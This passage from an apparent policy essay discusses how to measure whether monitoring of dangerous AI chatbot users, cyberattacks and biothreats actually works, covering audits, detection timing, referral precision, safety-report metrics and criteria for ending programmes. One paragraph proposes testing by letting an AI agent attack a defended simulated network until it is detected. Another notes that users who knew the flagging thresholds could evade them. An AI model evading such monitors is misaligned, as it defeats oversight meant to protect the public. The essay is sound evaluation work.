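### Checking a sample of what nobody flagged

Random audits can find misses that the testers did not foresee. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta has reviewers label a random sample of content views, then estimates what share of views contained violations. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. When violations are very rare, as with terrorist propaganda, the sample contains too few to estimate their share, so Meta publishes only an upper limit. The audits exclude private messages, the closest equivalent to a chatbot conversation.

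Rarity would be a much bigger problem in the chatbot example, where the detector missed 100 dangerous users among 1.2 billion. An audit of 100,000 unflagged accounts would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. If the auditors found none, they could conclude only that the company had probably missed fewer than 36,000 dangerous users.

Auditors can do better by looking more often where misses are likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that samples risky content more heavily and then corrects for the uneven sampling. If 80 of the 100 missed users are among the 100,000 unflagged accounts with the highest risk scores, auditors who check 10,000 of those accounts should find about eight. Because they checked one in ten, they could multiply by ten and report about 80 misses in that group, but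 the other 20 would remain nearly impossible to detect. Reviewers also can't know who will attack, so they would be judging who looks dangerous.

Changes in labelling can distort the results. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes a rise in the measured share of Instagram views showing nudity, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, to changes in its reviewers' training and procedures. Relabelling some old samples under the new rules would show how much of such a rise was real. Meta also plans to use AI for these measurements. If the auditing model resembles the detector, both may miss the same content, so people should still label part of the sample.

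### Timing the detection and the harm together

The time test requires the time to detection and the time to harm for each attack, because separate averages can hide failures. Suppose defenders detect three attacks after 1, 5 and 9 days, and the attacks cause harm after half a day, 20 days and 6 days, respectively. Harm comes before detection in two of the three attacks, even though the median time to detection (5 days) is shorter than the median time to harm (6 days).

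Farhang and Grossklags tried to make this comparison for old computer breaches and found only four usable pairs. To build a longer series, investigators could record four dates for every serious incident: the first visible sign, detection, the first harm and the end of the response. Attacks that defenders stop before any harm occurs will always lack the third date, and analysts who drop incomplete cases will exclude these successes.

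Simulated networks could fill this gap. Testers could let an AI agent attack a network defended by a working security team, record when the team would have removed the agent, and let a copy of the attack continue until it reached its target. Every run would then provide both the time to removal and the time to reach the target. Repeating this with each new model, against the same defenders and then against improved ones, would show which side was gaining.

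### Reviewing attacks and following up flags

After each attack, an independent review could ask whether there was a signal, whether anyone saw it and whether anyone acted on it. The US Cyber Safety Review Board did this in its 2024 report on a Chinese group's theft of officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud. The State Department had noticed the intrusion in logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers on a more expensive plan. Many other victims could not have seen the same signal, so the remedy was to give more customers the logs.

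In the Tumbler Ridge case, most of the answers have come from journalists and lawsuits. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that about a dozen employees discussed the shooter's account and that she allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. A full review would ask the same three questions about each service she used. Reviewing every attack, including those that attract little attention, would show where detection usually fails. For example, if 40 attackers had used monitored services, 30 had left a signal, ten of those signals had reached a reviewer and four had led to a referral, the most common failure would be that signals didn't reach a reviewer.

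To measure precision, someone has to find out what happened to the people flagged. Germany's federal police office (BKA) does part of this for reports from NCMEC. It received 205,728 reports in 2024 and found that 106,353 (52%) concerned something criminal under German law (BKA 2025). According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, it forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times, equivalent to 8% of the reports. Error doesn't explain all of the difference, since several reports may concern one case and some suspects can't be identified. A precision figure therefore means little unless the publisher says what counts as a correct report.

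For planned violence, follow-up also may not show whether a warning was correct. If police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one or there may never have been a plan. Researchers could compare people whose risk scores were just high enough for a referral with people whose scores were just too low, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Attacks are too rare to compare this way, so researchers would have to use more common outcomes, such as arrests for violence.

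### What OpenAI's first safety report would need

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data," but Rijo points out that OpenAI has not listed the figures and can decide for itself what is meaningful. These would be the most useful:

| Stage | Figures to publish |
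|---|---|
| Scanning | Accounts scanned, by country |
| Flags | Accounts flagged for possible violence, by type of threat, and the share that a person reviewed |
| Reviews | Accounts cleared, banned and escalated, and the time from the first worrying message to a decision |
| Referrals | People referred, by country and agency; threats to a particular person and wider plots; referrals that staff proposed and managers refused |
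| Outcomes | No police contact, offer of help, search, arrest, charge, conviction, cleared or unknown |
| False alarms | People cleared by the police, bans reversed on appeal, and injuries or other harm from police visits |
| Misses | Known attackers who used ChatGPT and how far each got through the process; banned users who returned; results of planted tests and audits |

OpenAI already publishes something similar for government requests in its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. In the second half of 2025, the company received 224 requests for data other than the content of conversations and disclosed data in 146 cases, affecting 307 accounts. It has also estimated how common some sensitive conversations are. According to the Cyberbullying Research Center, OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 560,000 users a week showed signs consistent with psychosis or mania.

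The report should give precision separately for violence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put the share of Facebook removals that were correct at more than 90%, but that figure covers many kinds of content. If a company were right about 95% of a million spam removals and 20% of a thousand violence cases, its overall precision would still be about 95%. Appeals would reveal few mistakes, because someone whom OpenAI wrongly refers may never find out.

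Since OpenAI has changed its referral criteria, it should also apply the old and new ones to the same sample of cases. This would show how much of the rise to over 200 referrals a quarter came from the new criteria. One edition can't show a trend, but there should be four by mid-2028.

### Results that should change minds

| Domain | Would suggest that detection keeps pace | Would suggest that it does not |
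|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Security teams stop each new model before harm at least as often as the last, and ordinary businesses detect a growing share of intrusions before data leaves | The share stopped in time falls with each new model, or only the best-defended organisations keep up |
| Biological threats | Even the laxest DNA providers stop planted orders, novices gain little from current models, and simulated outbreaks raise an alarm while contact tracing is still possible | Planted orders regularly get through somewhere, novices succeed several times as often with AI, or alarms come after tens of thousands of infections |
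| Dangerous users of AI | Companies had flagged and referred a growing share of known attackers in time for police to act | Most attackers went unnoticed, used models that nobody monitors, or attacked despite a timely referral |

These results need to be compared with the number of attackers, because if attempts increase, more attacks can get through even as the miss rate falls.

Evidence about dangerous users will take the longest to collect. If companies had flagged 15 of 30 known attackers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share flagged would run from about 31% to 69%, so even a change from 40% to 60% the next year could be due to chance.

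### When to stop a monitoring programme

Before a monitoring programme starts, the people who approve it should decide what would end it and what happens if the data needed to judge it are missing. The EU's temporary rules on message scanning, for example, required the European Commission to assess whether the scanning was proportionate, using data from companies and governments. In 2025 the Commission said the "available data are insufficient" to judge this, according to Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*, which opposes the scanning. The EU adopted new interim rules in July 2026 anyway. A stricter law would have let the scanning lapse unless its supporters could produce the data.

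A programme should end if anyone uses it against lawful political activity, whatever its benefits, because those in power could use it to stay in power. An outside body would need a log of every search and its purpose to find such uses. Other problems should end a programme if its operators can't reduce them by a set date. These include much higher false positive rates for one group, serious harm from police visits to innocent people, and a lasting fall in lawful questions about sensitive subjects. Researchers could measure that fall by comparing countries where monitoring begins at different times.

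The best evidence of monitoring's benefits would be cases in which it gave the first useful warning, police then found a weapon or other evidence outside the conversation, and nobody else would have raised the alarm in time. A programme that produced no such case in several years would be hard to justify. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board used a similar standard when it recommended ending the collection of Americans' phone records.

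Suppose OpenAI refers 800 people a year and independent reviewers confirm that 40 had real plans, 20 of which would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The police would have looked into 760 harmless people, or 38 for each plot that only the monitoring revealed. Many people would probably accept this if the police mostly made a phone call, but far fewer would if they broke down doors.

### What nobody can test or publish

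Some of the most important tests would be too dangerous to run. Nobody can release a deadly virus to see when airport sampling would detect it, or teach novices to make one, which is why Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus. A company also can't randomly ignore half of the users who seem about to kill someone. Researchers can use substitutes, such as adding the genetic sequence of an invented virus to a file of real wastewater sequences. This tests the software, but not whether the laboratory would have collected the virus.

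Other results are safe to collect but risky to publish. An attacker could use a list of the DNA companies that accepted planted orders to choose a supplier, and users who knew a chatbot's exact threshold for flagging could stay below it. But if companies keep everything secret, the public has to take their word that detection works.

Independent auditors with confidential access could partly solve this problem. They would choose their own samples, plant their own test cases and inspect the company's records. They would give the company the details so it could fix the weaknesses. Their public report would give a range for the miss rate, say whether it had risen or fallen since the last audit, and list anything the company had refused to show them. IAEA inspectors already work under similar confidentiality rules, and the Oversight Board read classified material and then published its conclusions.

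Auditors would need protection from the companies they examine. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace it, so a regulator should appoint the auditor and set its fee. Audits would also let more strangers read private conversations, which is a reason to keep samples small and remove names.

### Disagreements that evidence cannot settle

Much of the dispute is factual. People disagree about how much AI helps novices, how many people would attempt mass harm, what share of them detectors miss, and how much monitoring discourages lawful speech. Better measurement could narrow all of them, though it may not settle how many people would use a weapon that does not yet exist.

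Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Suppose everyone agreed that a programme prevented one mass shooting every two years and sent police to 760 harmless people a year. Someone who counted only the expected harm might approve, while someone who thought police should never visit a person without specific evidence would not. Similarly, two people could agree that the yearly risk of a catastrophe was 0.1% and still disagree about whether that justified watching everyone. If someone on either side can't name a result that would change their mind, they are probably arguing about how much risk or intrusion to accept, which voters and courts have to settle.
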